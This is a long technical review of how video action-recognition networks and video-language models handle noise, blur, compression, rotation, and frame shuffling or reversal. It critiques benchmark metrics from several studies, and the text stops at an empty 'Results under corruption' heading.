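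In the 2023 study, the networks differ most under noise. On Kinetics400-P, SlowFast loses 36 percentage points under noise and MViT loses 7. At the noise strengths tested, the convolutional networks keep 70 to 79 per cent of their accuracy under shot and speckle noise, but only 34 to 49 per cent under Gaussian and impulse noise. The first range uses a corrected value for SlowFast's shot noise score, which was misprinted.

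SlowFast keeps the smallest share of its accuracy under noise in both studies, on both Kinetics and SSv2, even though the groups trained and sampled the network differently. It may do poorly because its Fast pathway responds to the flicker of the noise. Schiappa and colleagues found that under strong noise on SSv2, SlowFast assigns a large share of the videos to one class, "Showing something next to something". An operator using it to count actions would then see a surge in that one action instead of random errors spread over 174 classes.

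Blur and rotation also cause large drops in accuracy on Kinetics400-P. The six networks keep between 63 and 82 per cent of their accuracy under motion blur, and between 65 and 87 per cent under a fixed rotation. X3D is the most robust of the six under defocus blur, at .85, compared with .83 for MViT and .80 for TimeSformer.

The two studies conflict on whether compression does more damage on SSv2 than on Kinetics. In the 2023 study, it does little damage on Kinetics400-P, where relative robustness ranges from .86 to .93, but much more on SSv2-P, where it ranges from .48 to .78. Schiappa and colleagues take this as a sign that SSv2 depends more on temporal learning. In the 2021 study, however, the relative damage is no greater on SSv2 than on Kinetics. The average network keeps about 90 per cent of its accuracy on Mini SSV2-C under either H.265 setting, compared with 90 and 85 per cent on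 Mini Kinetics-C.

Both studies include I3D, and their results for it differ widely. It keeps about 90 per cent of its accuracy under H.265 on Mini SSV2-C, but on SSv2-P it keeps 58 per cent under JPEG, 54 under MPEG-1 and 41 under MPEG-2. JPEG compresses each frame separately, so I3D can lose accuracy even without a codec that stores differences between frames. The older codecs, stronger settings or different training could each explain the discrepancy. X3D keeps 78 per cent on the same compressed SSv2-P videos, so the dataset alone can't account for I3D's loss. The SSv2-P figures are therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a model would lose under H.265 on footage of people handling objects.

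### Transformers and convolutional networks

On Kinetics, the evidence for transformers is strong. TimeSformer keeps 86.9 per cent of its accuracy on Mini Kinetics-C, against 75.9 to 82.0 per cent for the seven convolutional networks. Its accuracy on corrupted videos, 71.4 per cent, is higher than the clean accuracy of six of those networks. Part of its lead on corrupted videos comes from its much higher accuracy on clean ones. If 3D ResNet-50 had TimeSformer's clean accuracy and still kept its own share of that accuracy under corruption, it would reach about 66.7 per cent on corrupted videos, which would close 7.5 points of the 12.2-point gap between the two models.

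MViT and SlowFast, compared on Kinetics400-P, are more closely matched. They have 36.6 and 34.6 million parameters, need about 71 and 67 billion operations per clip, and have similar clean accuracy. Under noise, MViT keeps 91 per cent of its accuracy and SlowFast keeps 53 per cent. Size can't explain a difference that large, although the two networks also had different training recipes.

On SSv2, the advantage largely disappears for corruptions of the picture itself. In the 2023 study, X3D keeps a larger share of its accuracy than TimeSformer under all four kinds of noise, all three of blur and all three of compression. It is also slightly ahead under fixed rotation and translation. TimeSformer catches up in the overall mean because it does better on the frame-order tests and on a corruption that rotates each frame by a different angle. The robustness scores also imply that X3D has higher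 clean accuracy, about 61 per cent against 56, so the larger share it keeps isn't due to a low starting accuracy.

The 2021 results on SSv2 show the same pattern when broken down by corruption. TimeSformer has the highest average relative robustness, but I3D keeps a larger share of its accuracy on eight of the twelve corruptions, including shot noise, fog and both kinds of compression. Much of TimeSformer's lead comes from rain. If rain were excluded, its relative robustness would be 81.8 per cent and I3D's 81.3. The average therefore makes TimeSformer's advantage look more general than it is, though someone using a model outdoors might reasonably choose it for its performance in rain.

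A convolutional network does better than the transformer under noise on SSv2 in both studies, but that network is I3D in one study and X3D in the other. I3D keeps 75 per cent of its accuracy under shot noise in the 2021 study and 53 per cent in the 2023 study. These figures are not directly comparable because the corruption settings differ, but they give little reason to treat noise resistance as a fixed property of an architecture.

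Training from scratch on UCF101 helps separate the effects of architecture from those of pretraining. Without pretraining, MViT has a relative robustness of .78 under noise, compared with .40 to .51 for the convolutional networks, so its resistance to noise does not depend on pretraining on Kinetics. Under camera motion, MViT scores .55, behind R3D (.74), I3D (.71) and X3D (.63) and just ahead of SlowFast (.51). The pattern is much the same on HMDB51-P, where MViT is far ahead under noise and level with SlowFast in last place under camera motion.

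Translation is the worst or nearly the worst camera corruption for MViT trained from scratch, which keeps 48 per cent of its accuracy on UCF101-P and 32 per cent on HMDB51-P. A convolutional filter responds to a pattern in the same way wherever it appears, whereas a transformer has to learn more of this from examples. That could explain why MViT loses so much accuracy on translated video after training on the small UCF101 dataset. It can't be the whole explanation, because SlowFast is convolutional and does no better.

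These comparisons rest on very few transformers. The 2021 study includes one, and the 2023 study includes two on Kinetics and one on SSv2. The 2023 study's text also describes MViT results on SSv2, but its tables don't include them. Each transformer also differs from the convolutional networks in training, number of frames or starting weights, so two or three cases cannot show what attention contributes.

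Experiments on still images have controlled some of these differences. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021), Bai, Mei and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, an image transformer of similar size. They trained both for 100 passes through ImageNet, without extra data, and the two models had almost identical clean accuracy (76.9 and 76.8 per cent). DeiT-S had the lower error score on ImageNet-C, 48.0 compared with 57.9 for ResNet-50.

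Copying the transformer's whole training recipe only lowered ResNet-50's error score to 55.6, partly because the transformer's optimiser did not suit ResNet-50. The best recipe kept ResNet-50's usual optimiser, lowered the learning rate more gradually, and augmented the training data with randomly distorted images and blends of pairs of images. It lowered the score to 52.3, which narrowed the gap with the transformer from 9.9 points to 4.3.

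Bai and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the transformer's architecture. When they trained each network to imitate the other's outputs, ResNet-50 still did worse (54.2) than DeiT-S (49.3). This supports their conclusion that the architecture matters, but their own figures show that the training recipe accounts for more than half of the original difference on ImageNet-C. The transformer's advantage did not extend to adversarial attacks, where a ResNet-50 with the transformer's activation function matched DeiT-S after both had trained on attacked images.

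Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, objected that training both networks with the same recipe can handicap one of them. They used the best recipe for each network, which usually included pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of photographs. They also included ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that borrows many design choices from transformers but has no attention. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, a transformer of the same size, were nearly level on four datasets of unusual images, with ConvNeXt-L ahead on three by 0.1 to 1.2 points and behind on the fourth by 1.3. None of the four was ImageNet-C, so this doesn't overturn the result for common corruptions, but it shows that an older ResNet represents convolutional networks poorly.

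Some features that improve robustness may have little to do with attention. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) describes a convolutional network whose first layer cuts the image into separate patches, as a transformer does. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, its performance improved by at least 1.2 per cent on every robustness benchmark tested. Larger filters and fewer activation and normalisation layers also helped. Neither of the two video studies tested a convolutional network with this combination of changes, so their results show that particular transformers did better on Kinetics, but not that attention was the cause.

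### Supervised pretraining

Schiappa and colleagues conclude that pretraining improves robustness, and that it helps transformers more than convolutional networks. The pretraining was supervised and used the labelled videos of Kinetics-400. Each pair in the table below lists the version trained from scratch first, then the pretrained version. The clean accuracies were calculated from the published robustness scores and are accurate to within one or two percentage points.

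| UCF101-P | Clean accuracy | Noise | Blur | Compression | Camera motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3D | 59 / 82 | .40 / .55 | .51 / .55 | .86 / .65 | .74 / .76 |
| I3D | 59 / 79 | .51 / .62 | .59 / .57 | .89 / .63 | .71 / .71 |
| SlowFast | 71 / 85 | .45 / .52 | .62 / .59 | .86 / .70 | .51 / .62 |
| X3D | 58 / 82 | .44 / .31 | .76 / .62 | .93 / .86 | .63 / .72 |
| MViT | 68 / 95 | .78 / .87 | .67 / .79 | .94 / .83 | .55 / .89 |

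Pretraining raises clean accuracy by 14 to 27 points, but its effect on relative robustness depends on the corruption. Under camera motion, MViT's relative robustness rises from .55 to .89. Its accuracy rises from about 37 to about 85 per cent, far more than that of any convolutional network. MViT seems to have learned from large quantities of labelled video to handle shifted and tilted pictures, which it could not learn from UCF101 alone.

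Every network tested both with and without pretraining has lower relative robustness to compression when pretrained. R3D falls from .86 to .65, and I3D from .89 to .63. Pretraining still raises accuracy on compressed videos from 54 to about 71 per cent for X3D, and from 64 to 79 per cent for MViT. For R3D, I3D and SlowFast, accuracy on these videos is within about two percentage points of what it is without pretraining, so compression removes nearly all of the accuracy they gain from it.

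X3D shows the same problem under noise. Pretraining adds about 24 points to its accuracy on clean videos, but X3D classifies only about a quarter of the noisy videos correctly with or without it. The improvement on clean test videos would mislead someone choosing X3D for a dark site.

The compression result mostly does not recur on HMDB51-P, where pretraining changes relative robustness to compression by between −.04 and +.02, using the corrected score for X3D. The networks and pretraining data are the same for both datasets, so the large losses on UCF101-P must depend on something about that dataset or the training on it. UCF101's low resolution could contribute if pretrained networks rely on fine detail and compression leaves too little of it in small frames, but the study did not test this.

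Other effects of pretraining are more consistent across the two datasets. On HMDB51-P, pretraining again greatly raises MViT's score under camera motion, from .52 to .82, and again lowers X3D's score under noise, from .54 to .34. Under blur, however, it raises MViT's score on UCF101-P but lowers it on HMDB51-P, from .77 to .71.

The claim that transformers benefit more from pretraining is based on MViT, the only transformer tested with and without it, and does not hold for every type of corruption. Under noise on UCF101-P, pretraining raises the scores of R3D and I3D by .15 and .11 and that of MViT by .09, partly because MViT's score without pretraining is already much closer to 1. Under camera motion, MViT gains .34, while the largest gain for a convolutional model is .11. Results from a single transformer trained on two small datasets cannot establish how transformers in general respond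 to pretraining.

### Model size and computation

Yi and colleagues found that robustness rises with both a network's capacity and the computation it needs, and they warn that the trend towards efficient video models may reduce robustness. Schiappa and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about capacity. They attribute the difference to their use of the full Kinetics and SSv2 datasets along with UCF101 and HMDB51.

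The 2021 study first compares three networks that share a ResNet-50 backbone. 3D ResNet-50 needs 180.2 billion operations per sample, SlowFast 46.5 billion and X3D-M 17.5 billion. On Mini Kinetics-C, relative robustness falls with the number of operations, from 81.1 per cent for 3D ResNet-50 to 78.5 for SlowFast and 77.6 for X3D-M. (The paper's text gives the gap between the first and last as 13.5 per cent, but the figures in its table differ by 3.5 points.) On Mini SSV2-C, X3D-M has the highest relative robustness at 78.7 per cent, although it needs the fewest operations, followed by 3D ResNet-50 at 76.8 and SlowFast at 74.3.

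The comparison between 3D ResNet-18 and 3D ResNet-50 is cleaner because the two networks belong to the same family and differ in depth. The deeper network is more accurate on corrupted videos, by 5.9 points on Mini Kinetics-C and 3.3 on Mini SSV2-C, and also on clean videos, by 6.8 and 4.4 points. Relative robustness barely changes, rising from 80.5 to 81.1 per cent on Kinetics and falling from 76.9 to 76.8 per cent on SSV2. The deeper network is the better choice if it fits the available hardware, but mainly because it recognises actions better in general.

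In the 2023 study, X3D is the main counterexample to the idea that larger networks are more robust. It has 3.8 million parameters, about a ninth of SlowFast's 34.6 million, and needs about a thirteenth of the computation. Its mean relative robustness on Kinetics400-P is .80, the same as that of R3D and I3D and slightly above that of SlowFast. On SSv2-P it scores far higher than both I3D and SlowFast. Among the transformers, MViT has less than a third of TimeSformer's 122 million parameters but scores higher on Kinetics400-P, .91 against .88. However, the pretrained X3D has the lowest noise score of all the pretrained networks on both UCF101-P and HMDB51-P.

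Much of the disagreement comes from the use of different scores. Yi and colleagues rank networks by mean corrupted accuracy, while Schiappa and colleagues base their conclusion on relative robustness. If both groups had compared the ResNets only on relative robustness, they would have found little benefit from network size.

Training is another likely cause. In the 2021 study, X3D-M has the lowest clean accuracy of all eight networks on Mini Kinetics, more than 10 points below 3D ResNet-50. In the 2023 study, which uses publicly available weights for X3D, its implied clean accuracy on Kinetics-400 is about 76 per cent, slightly above R3D's 74. The common training recipe of 2021 may have suited X3D poorly, which would make an efficient network look fragile for reasons unrelated to its size. The use of only half of Kinetics is a less convincing explanation, because large networks usually need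 more training data, and a smaller dataset should therefore have weakened the advantage of size that the 2021 study reports.

The choice of networks makes it harder to isolate the effect of capacity on robustness. In the 2021 study, TimeSformer has 121.3 million parameters, while the largest convolutional network, 3D ResNet-50, has 46.4 million. Including TimeSformer in a trend across sizes mixes the effect of capacity with that of architecture and possibly pretraining. Parameter counts can also be misleading within one family. Pinto and colleagues point to two versions of an image transformer, ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16, that have almost the same number of parameters but need about 15 billion and 61 billion operations, respectively. ViT-L/32 is less accurate and less robust than even the much smaller ViT-B/32.

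A convincing test of how network size affects robustness would train several sizes of the same network, tune the training recipe for each, start them from comparable weights and repeat the training runs. The two ResNets in the 2021 study come closest, but there are only two sizes and one reported result for each, so their 0.6-point difference in relative robustness on Kinetics could easily be due to chance.

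## Experiments that disturb the order and timing of frames

Corruptions such as a reversed clip or a stalled stream can leave every visible frame sharp, so they test what a model learns from the sequence of frames. They reduce accuracy only slightly on Kinetics, but some reduce it by more than three quarters on SSv2. How to interpret these results depends on whether the corruption changes a clip's correct label.

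### What each corruption does to eight frames

Suppose a model receives eight frames of a hand lifting the lid of a box, numbered from 1 (closed) to 8 (open). In the table, a prime marks a frame with a damaged picture. In the two transmission examples, the encoder has stored frame 7 as a complete picture, so the earlier damage doesn't carry over into it.

| Corruption | Frames | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
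| None | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 | opening |
| Reversal | 8 7 6 5 4 3 2 1 | closing |
| Shuffling within segments (jumbling) | 3 1 4 2, 6 8 5 7 | opening, while segments are short |
| Shuffling of segments (box jumbling) | 5 6, 1 2, 7 8, 3 4 | hard to tell |
| Freezing | 1 2 2 2 5 6 6 8 | opening, unless the freeze hides it |
| Changed sampling rate | 1 3 5 7 9 11 13 15 | opening |
| Frame-rate conversion | 1 3 5 7 | opening |
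| Bit error | 1 2 3′ 4′ 5′ 6′ 7 8 | opening |
| Packet loss | 1 2 2 4′ 5′ 6′ 7 8 | opening |

When the sampling rate changes, the software still has the whole video but picks frames that are farther apart, so the same eight-frame clip covers twice as much time. Frame-rate conversion removes half the frames before the software receives the video, and the software fills its clip from the rest. In the packet loss example, the decoder is missing frame 3, so it shows frame 2 again and uses the wrong picture to reconstruct the next three frames.

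### Kinetics and SSv2 compared

The ranges below come from subtracting each network's corrupted accuracy from its clean accuracy in Yi and colleagues' results. For frame rate and bit errors on Mini Kinetics-C, they are slightly wider than the ranges in the paper's text.

| Accuracy lost, eight networks (points) | Mini Kinetics-C | Mini SSV2-C |
|---|---|---|
| Frame-rate conversion | 0.7–1.9 | 3.4–11.9 |
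| Motion blur | 11.4–22.4 | 15.4–28.4 |
| Bit error | 9.5–12.5 | 11.5–14.4 |
| Packet loss | 6.5–7.6 | 6.0–8.5 |

Yi and colleagues conclude that models trained on SSv2 are more sensitive to temporal corruptions than those trained on Kinetics. Means over the eight networks, calculated from the published values, support this conclusion. Relative robustness to spatial corruptions is 73 per cent on both datasets, while relative robustness to temporal ones is 88 per cent on Kinetics and 81 per cent on SSv2. But the difference comes mostly from frame-rate conversion and motion blur, while packet loss causes a drop of about 7 points on either dataset.

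Transmission errors reduced the networks' accuracy on Kinetics only moderately, even though Yi and colleagues report that a person could not recognise some of the damaged frames. This may be because a few intact frames are enough to identify an object such as a violin.

Frame-rate conversion is the cleanest test of timing in the 2021 study because it does not damage the remaining frames. On Mini SSV2-C, the seven convolutional networks lose 9.5 to 11.9 points, while TimeSformer loses 3.4. The shortage of frames in short videos affects every network equally, so it can't explain why TimeSformer loses about a third as much as the others. The difference may be because convolutions depend more on the spacing between neighbouring frames.

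Schiappa and colleagues found a much wider gap between the datasets when they changed the order of frames. The scores are relative robustness.

| | Kinetics400-P, six networks | SSv2-P: I3D | SlowFast | X3D | TimeSformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sampling rate | .92–.96 | .60 | .64 | .88 | .98 |
| Reversal | .92–.96 | .23 | .22 | .26 | .46 |
| Jumbling | .89–.97 | .56 | .58 | .88 | .98 |
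| Box jumbling | .94–.99 | .77 | .48 | .40 | .74 |
| Freezing | .95–.99 | .43 | .49 | .65 | .76 |

The reversal test also varies the number of skipped frames, so the sampling-rate test is a fairer baseline for it than the clean score. On SSv2-P, changing the sampling rate alone reduces I3D's accuracy by 40 per cent. It reduces TimeSformer's by only 2 per cent, so nearly all of TimeSformer's drop in the reversal test comes from the reversal.

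On Kinetics400-P, five of the six networks have identical scores in the two rows, and MViT's scores differ by .01. Reversal may do no further harm there, but a copying error is hard to rule out because the rows for UCF101-P and HMDB51-P are duplicated. The high jumbling scores are better evidence that Kinetics models need little information about order.

TimeSformer's jumbling score on SSv2-P is also doubtful. At level 5, the 64-frame segments can hold a whole five-second video at 12 frames per second, so the shuffle should scramble the entire action. But the score averages .98 over five levels, so the loss at level 5 was at most about a tenth, even if the other four levels caused none. By comparison, a version of TimeSformer that Bertasius and colleagues trained without attention between frames reached only 62 per cent of the full version's accuracy on SSv2. The frames TimeSformer received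 in the jumbling test were probably less disordered than the setting implies. Its jumbling and sampling-rate scores are also identical, as are X3D's, so part of TimeSformer's lead on timing may be an error.

Errors under these corruptions are concentrated in certain classes. SlowFast's most frequent incorrect prediction on SSv2 is "Hitting something with something". Schiappa and colleagues suggest that jumbled frames make one object seem to strike another at random moments. A faulty connection that jumbles frames could therefore cause false alarms for an operator monitoring for collisions.

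### When a high score is a bad sign

*Retro-Actions* (2019) divides actions into three groups by how reversing the video affects them. Invariant actions, such as rubbing hands together, keep their label. Equivariant actions, such as opening and closing, swap labels. Irreversible actions, such as tearing paper, become physically impossible.

A network can learn to recognise some actions from reversed videos of their opposites. In the *Retro-Actions* experiments on Jester, a collection of hand gestures, a network learned 7 of the 27 classes this way, without any real examples of them. It reached 92.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 94.9 per cent for a network trained on real examples of every class.

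Schiappa and colleagues keep the original label for every reversed video. In a test set of 100 videos, for example, 60 might have the same correct label when reversed, while the other 40 show opening or closing in equal numbers. A model that recognises everything, including direction, gets all 100 right on clean videos, but only 60 of its answers match the original labels after reversal, so its relative robustness is .60. A model that recognises the objects but can only guess the direction gets about 80 right both forwards and backwards, so its relative robustness is 1.00. The second model therefore ranks above the first, although a user would want the opposite ranking.

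A better score would compare the answer with the label that is correct after reversal. If R(x) is the reversed video and τ(y) is the label that action y acquires, the quantity to measure is

P[f(R(x)) = τ(y)]

where τ(y) = y for invariant actions, and irreversible ones are left out. On this measure, the model that follows direction gets 100 per cent and the other still gets 80.

The action "pushing something from left to right" shows why τ must be worked out carefully. When the video is played backwards, the object moves from right to left and the hand leads it, so the correct label is "pulling from right to left". A model that still answers "pushing from left to right" has ignored the order of the frames, but the 2023 benchmark counts its answer as correct.

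This makes TimeSformer's reversal score of .46 ambiguous. The score implies that the model gives about 26 per cent of reversed SSv2 videos their original label, compared with 14 to 16 per cent for the three convolutional networks. TimeSformer could be better at recognising invariant actions despite the disturbance, or less sensitive to direction. Schiappa and colleagues favour the first explanation and point out that TimeSformer's features keep opposite actions in separate clusters even under strong reversal. But the clusters could be separate whether a reversed "opening" lands among the openings or the closings, so they don't settle the question. Separate results for invariant and equivariant classes would, but the published averages combine them.

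Freezing, packet loss and lower frame rates usually preserve the label, so a low score under them is a failure by the model unless the missing frames contained the action. Reversal can change the label, so I3D's score of .43 under freezing is more worrying for someone with an unreliable connection than its .23 under reversal. Shuffling frames within short segments leaves the order of events recognisable, but a thorough shuffle can make "opening" and "closing" equally reasonable answers.

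### Rotation that changes from frame to frame

Schiappa and colleagues tested videos with every frame tilted by the same angle, which is a spatial corruption, and videos with each frame tilted by a different angle, which adds movement that was not in the scene.

| Relative robustness | Kinetics400-P: fixed | Varying | SSv2-P: fixed | Varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | .65 | .93 | .74 | .30 |
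| SlowFast | .70 | .83 | .76 | .10 |
| X3D | .71 | .87 | .72 | .39 |
| TimeSformer | .82 | .97 | .71 | .73 |

On Kinetics, the varying rotation does less harm than the fixed one. Schiappa and colleagues suggest that this is because random angles leave some frames close to upright, whereas a fixed tilt affects them all. The random angles may also be smaller on average, by half if both tests have the same maximum angle.

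On SSv2, the three convolutional networks do worse under varying rotation than under fixed rotation, which smaller angles cannot explain. When the whole picture rotates back and forth, the path of a hand across the table becomes hard to separate from the rotation. TimeSformer scores about the same in both tests, so the added movement does not affect every design equally. The dataset also doesn't fully explain which rotation is harder, since on UCF101-P most pretrained convolutional networks do better under varying rotation, but the pretrained SlowFast does worse (.57, compared with .63 under fixed rotation).

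Variation between frames does not always reduce accuracy much. The translation test also moves the crop at random over time, yet the four networks keep 92 or 93 per cent of their accuracy on SSv2-P. The shifts may be too small to obscure the action. Researchers who test camera shake therefore need to report how far the picture moves between frames as well as how far it moves overall.

### How many actions need time at all

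In *What Makes a Video a Video*, Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018) had already tested how much a video network uses motion. They filled the 16-frame input clip of C3D, an early 3D convolutional network, with copies of a single frame. Accuracy fell from 79 to 54 per cent on UCF101 and from 47 to 31 per cent on Kinetics.

Most of that loss had causes other than the missing motion. C3D had never seen a motionless clip in training, and the chosen frame might not have shown the action. Huang and colleagues corrected for the unfamiliar input by training a second network to turn a still frame into a plausible moving clip, without using class labels or the real motion. They also tried many frames from each clip and kept the one for which C3D's prediction was most confident. These changes reduced the loss to 6 points on UCF101 and 5 on Kinetics, which they treat as upper limits on the contribution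 of real motion.

Accuracy without the original motion was within one percentage point of accuracy with it for about 40 per cent of UCF101 classes and 35 per cent of Kinetics classes. Motion mattered least for walking a dog, and push-ups were among the actions for which it mattered most. The correction also matters for newer tests that freeze or shuffle frames, because accuracy can drop due to unusual input as well as missing information about time.

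In *Only Time Can Tell*, Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues (2019) tested people instead of a network, so that the answer would not depend on one network's abilities. Viewers still see false motion between shuffled frames. To prevent this, the experimenters showed successive frames alternately on the left and right of the screen. Viewers then chose the action from a list of 5 to 15 related ones.

The experimenters selected classes that viewers recognised at least 70 per cent of the time when the frames were in the correct order. Shuffling the frames also had to reduce recognition by at least 40 percentage points for Kinetics and 60 for the first version of Something-Something. They then added classes that viewers often confused with these, which gave 50 "temporal" classes, 32 from the 400 in Kinetics and 18 from the 174 in Something-Something. Recognition of ski jumping fell by 73 points because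 viewers mistook the shuffled clips for other kinds of skiing.

The different thresholds make the two counts hard to compare, and easy answer options may have helped viewers. Still, people could identify many Something-Something actions from shuffled frames, even though the dataset was designed to make objects uninformative. A folded cloth or a fallen stack often shows what must have come first. An average over SSv2 therefore includes many videos that are weak tests of a model's use of time.

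### Do pretrained models encode the arrow of time?

Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, claim that one family of newer models does. They compared four pretrained networks with about 300 million parameters each. V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1, both from Meta, learn by predicting the internal features of hidden parts of a video. VideoMAEv2 learns by reconstructing the hidden pixels. Google's VideoPrism learns partly by matching videos to text. The researchers froze each network's weights and trained a small classifier, or probe, to name SSv2 actions from the network's output.

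The timing tests used 1,738 SSv2 videos. Accuracy on the unaltered videos was 63.6 per cent for V-JEPA 2.1, 61.6 for V-JEPA 2, 43.5 for VideoMAEv2 and 20.6 for VideoPrism. All four models kept moderate accuracy on videos with whole segments shuffled, but VideoMAEv2's accuracy collapsed when frames were interleaved at a finer scale.

For reversal, Alrasheed and colleagues avoid the problem with original labels by checking whether the answer turns into its opposite. Their Directional Semantic Coherence Score is

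DSCS = r_sem × (1 − cos_rev)

Here r_sem is the share of changed answers that switch to an opposite action, such as from pushing to pulling, and cos_rev is the cosine similarity between the encoder's features for the original and reversed video, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If 80 per cent of the changed answers are opposites and the similarity is .40, the score is .80 × (1 − .40) = .48. On SSv2, the V-JEPA models score 2.4 times as high as VideoMAEv2 and 9 times as high as VideoPrism.

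Alrasheed and colleagues conclude that only predictive models encode direction, but their score, r_sem, cannot establish this. It leaves out answers that stay the same when a video is reversed. If a model changes 10 answers out of 1,000 and 8 become opposites, r_sem is .80, although the model has mostly ignored the reversal. The score also favours accurate models. VideoPrism misidentifies almost four fifths of the clean videos, and there is little reason to expect a wrong answer to become a meaningful opposite. It would be fairer to test each model only on reversible videos that it labels correctly when they are played forwards.

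The similarity term has a different problem. Alrasheed and colleagues compute it token by token. If they compare tokens in the same time slot, the first slot holds a closed box in one version and an open box in the other. Similarity would then drop even for an encoder that processed every frame separately and encoded nothing about direction. Similarity values also don't mean the same thing in every model. VideoPrism's stays above .77 even when pure noise replaces the video, so a value of .85 under reversal does not necessarily show that reversal had little effect on the model.

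Alrasheed and colleagues tested this more directly on EGTEA Gaze+, a set of first-person kitchen videos. They chose 17 pairs of opposite actions on the same object, such as opening and closing a fridge, and trained a linear classifier on the frozen features to tell the actions apart.

| EGTEA Gaze+ | r_sem | cos_rev | DSCS | Opposite pairs (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | .771 | .366 | .489 | 66.0% |
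| V-JEPA 2.1 | .811 | .482 | .420 | 63.1% |
| VideoMAEv2 | .609 | .565 | .265 | 56.8% |
| VideoPrism | .425 | .851 | .063 | 60.7% |

The V-JEPA models do best on the opposite pairs, but they are still wrong about a third of the time with only two choices. VideoPrism does better than VideoMAEv2 on these pairs, although its DSCS is less than a quarter as high. When reversal changes VideoMAEv2's answer, the new answer is the opposite action 61 per cent of the time, which contradicts the claim that only the V-JEPA models respond meaningfully to reversal. The paired videos can also differ in their final state, so even this test does not completely isolate direction.

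More training video does not seem to explain the V-JEPA lead. The original V-JEPA was trained on about 2 million clips and V-JEPA 2 on 22 million, yet their SSv2 similarities under reversal are close (.391 and .408). But V-JEPA 2.1, at .578, is closer to VideoMAEv2 (.624) than to V-JEPA 2, although it shares V-JEPA 2's general training method. The models also differ in clip length and resolution. Alrasheed and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that their results are consistent with an effect of the training method but do not isolate it.

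They also argue that sensitivity to temporal direction must come from pretraining because the encoders stay frozen. However, the SSv2 probe has its own attention layers and can learn to compare early tokens with late ones, as long as the encoder preserves the necessary information. In *Chirality in Action*, Bagad and Zisserman (2025) adapted a sequence of frozen image features without using action labels, and the result separated opposite actions better than much larger video models did. The evidence supports a V-JEPA advantage in telling opposite actions apart, but not the claim that only V-JEPA can detect the direction of time.

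### Frame order in video-language models

A video-language model answers questions about frames in words, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of a model that chooses from a fixed list of actions. In *What Happens When* (2025), two sizes of one such model, LLaVA-OneVision, kept over 82 per cent of their accuracy on nine video benchmarks when the frames were shuffled. The paper attributes this to questions that a model can answer from isolated frames and general knowledge.

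*Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports that shuffling frames slightly raised Qwen2.5-VL's emotion recognition score on one dataset, from .245 to .251, while vision-only networks trained for the task dropped sharply. The paper calls a similar result for Qwen3-VL definitive evidence that the model treats a video as an unordered bag of frames. The sharp drop in the specialised networks makes that plausible, but they may also have failed because shuffled faces were unlike anything in their training, just as C3D failed on motionless clips.

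A model can also follow the order of frames without getting it from the pictures. Video-language models attach a position number to each frame. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) reversed the frames but kept the position numbers of the forward video. Molmo2 still reported the forward events almost as accurately as usual, so it was relying on the numbers. Qwen3-VL more often reported the reversed event that the frames showed. The two models had looked the same on overall benchmark scores.

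Training can raise a model's accuracy on ordered video without improving its use of frame order. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) examines an 8-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Accuracy rose from 37.1 to 41.9 per cent with ordered frames and from 40.0 to 42.9 per cent with shuffled ones. The largest gain was with no video, from 17.1 to 27.6 per cent. After training, the model still scored slightly higher with shuffled frames than with ordered ones.

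General benchmarks are a poor substitute for direct tests of frame order when choosing a model for order-sensitive work. *IsoVRBench* (2026) tested nine reward models, which score the quality of generated videos. Their rankings on existing benchmarks correlated at only −0.15 to +0.37 with their rankings on a frame-shuffling test, though nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

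Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025), in *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, tried to make a model sensitive to temporal direction by rewarding it for interpreting forward and reversed videos differently. The largest gains in accuracy were more than 20 per cent on their own test of temporal direction and more than 10 per cent on standard video questions. Such a reward suits actions like opening and closing, but rubbing hands together is the same action in either direction, so the model should give the same answer for both.

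## Corruption tests on models pretrained on web-scale video

The networks in the 2021 and 2023 benchmark studies learned mostly from labelled videos and photographs, while newer video models first learn from far larger collections without action labels. Alrasheed and colleagues tested four of these newer models on corrupted pictures and reversed clips. V-JEPA 2.1, the newest, had the highest accuracy at every severity level. They attribute this to what V-JEPA models learn to predict during pretraining, but their measurements support that explanation less well than they support the ranking.

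### What the models learn to predict

The V-JEPA models and VideoMAEv2 learn by filling gaps. Suppose training hides part of a video of someone opening a box. An encoder E turns the visible part v into features, and a second network uses these to predict the hidden part h. In simplified form, training reduces one of these distances D:

VideoMAEv2: D[d(E(v)), h]

V-JEPA: D[p(E(v)), T(h)]

Here d outputs pixels, p outputs features, and T computes the features of the hidden part. VideoMAEv2 therefore has to reproduce the shade and grain of the cardboard. V-JEPA only has to match features, so if T gives nearly the same features for a grainy lid and a clean one, encoding the grain doesn't reduce the error. Alrasheed and colleagues argue that this makes V-JEPA less sensitive to corruptions that change the pixels but not the action.

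VideoPrism combines masked prediction with captions. Its contrastive training pulls the features of a video towards those of its own caption and away from those of other captions. A caption such as "a woman opens a parcel" helps the encoder recognise parcels but may carry little information about how the hand moves.

The probe classifies actions using the output of a frozen encoder, which gives it one feature vector for each patch of the clip. It weights and combines these vectors in two attention layers, then computes a score for every action. The probe has about 15.9 million parameters, roughly 5 per cent as many as the encoder.

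Every encoder got the same type of probe, so none had the advantage of a larger classifier. But a low score can also mean that the information is there in a form this probe can't use. VideoPrism reaches only 29.9 per cent on clean SSv2 videos, against 71.8 for V-JEPA 2.1. The study did not check VideoPrism's score against a published result. It did so only for V-JEPA 1, an older version of V-JEPA, which scored 70.3 per cent against the 69.5 its developers had published.

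### Results under corruption

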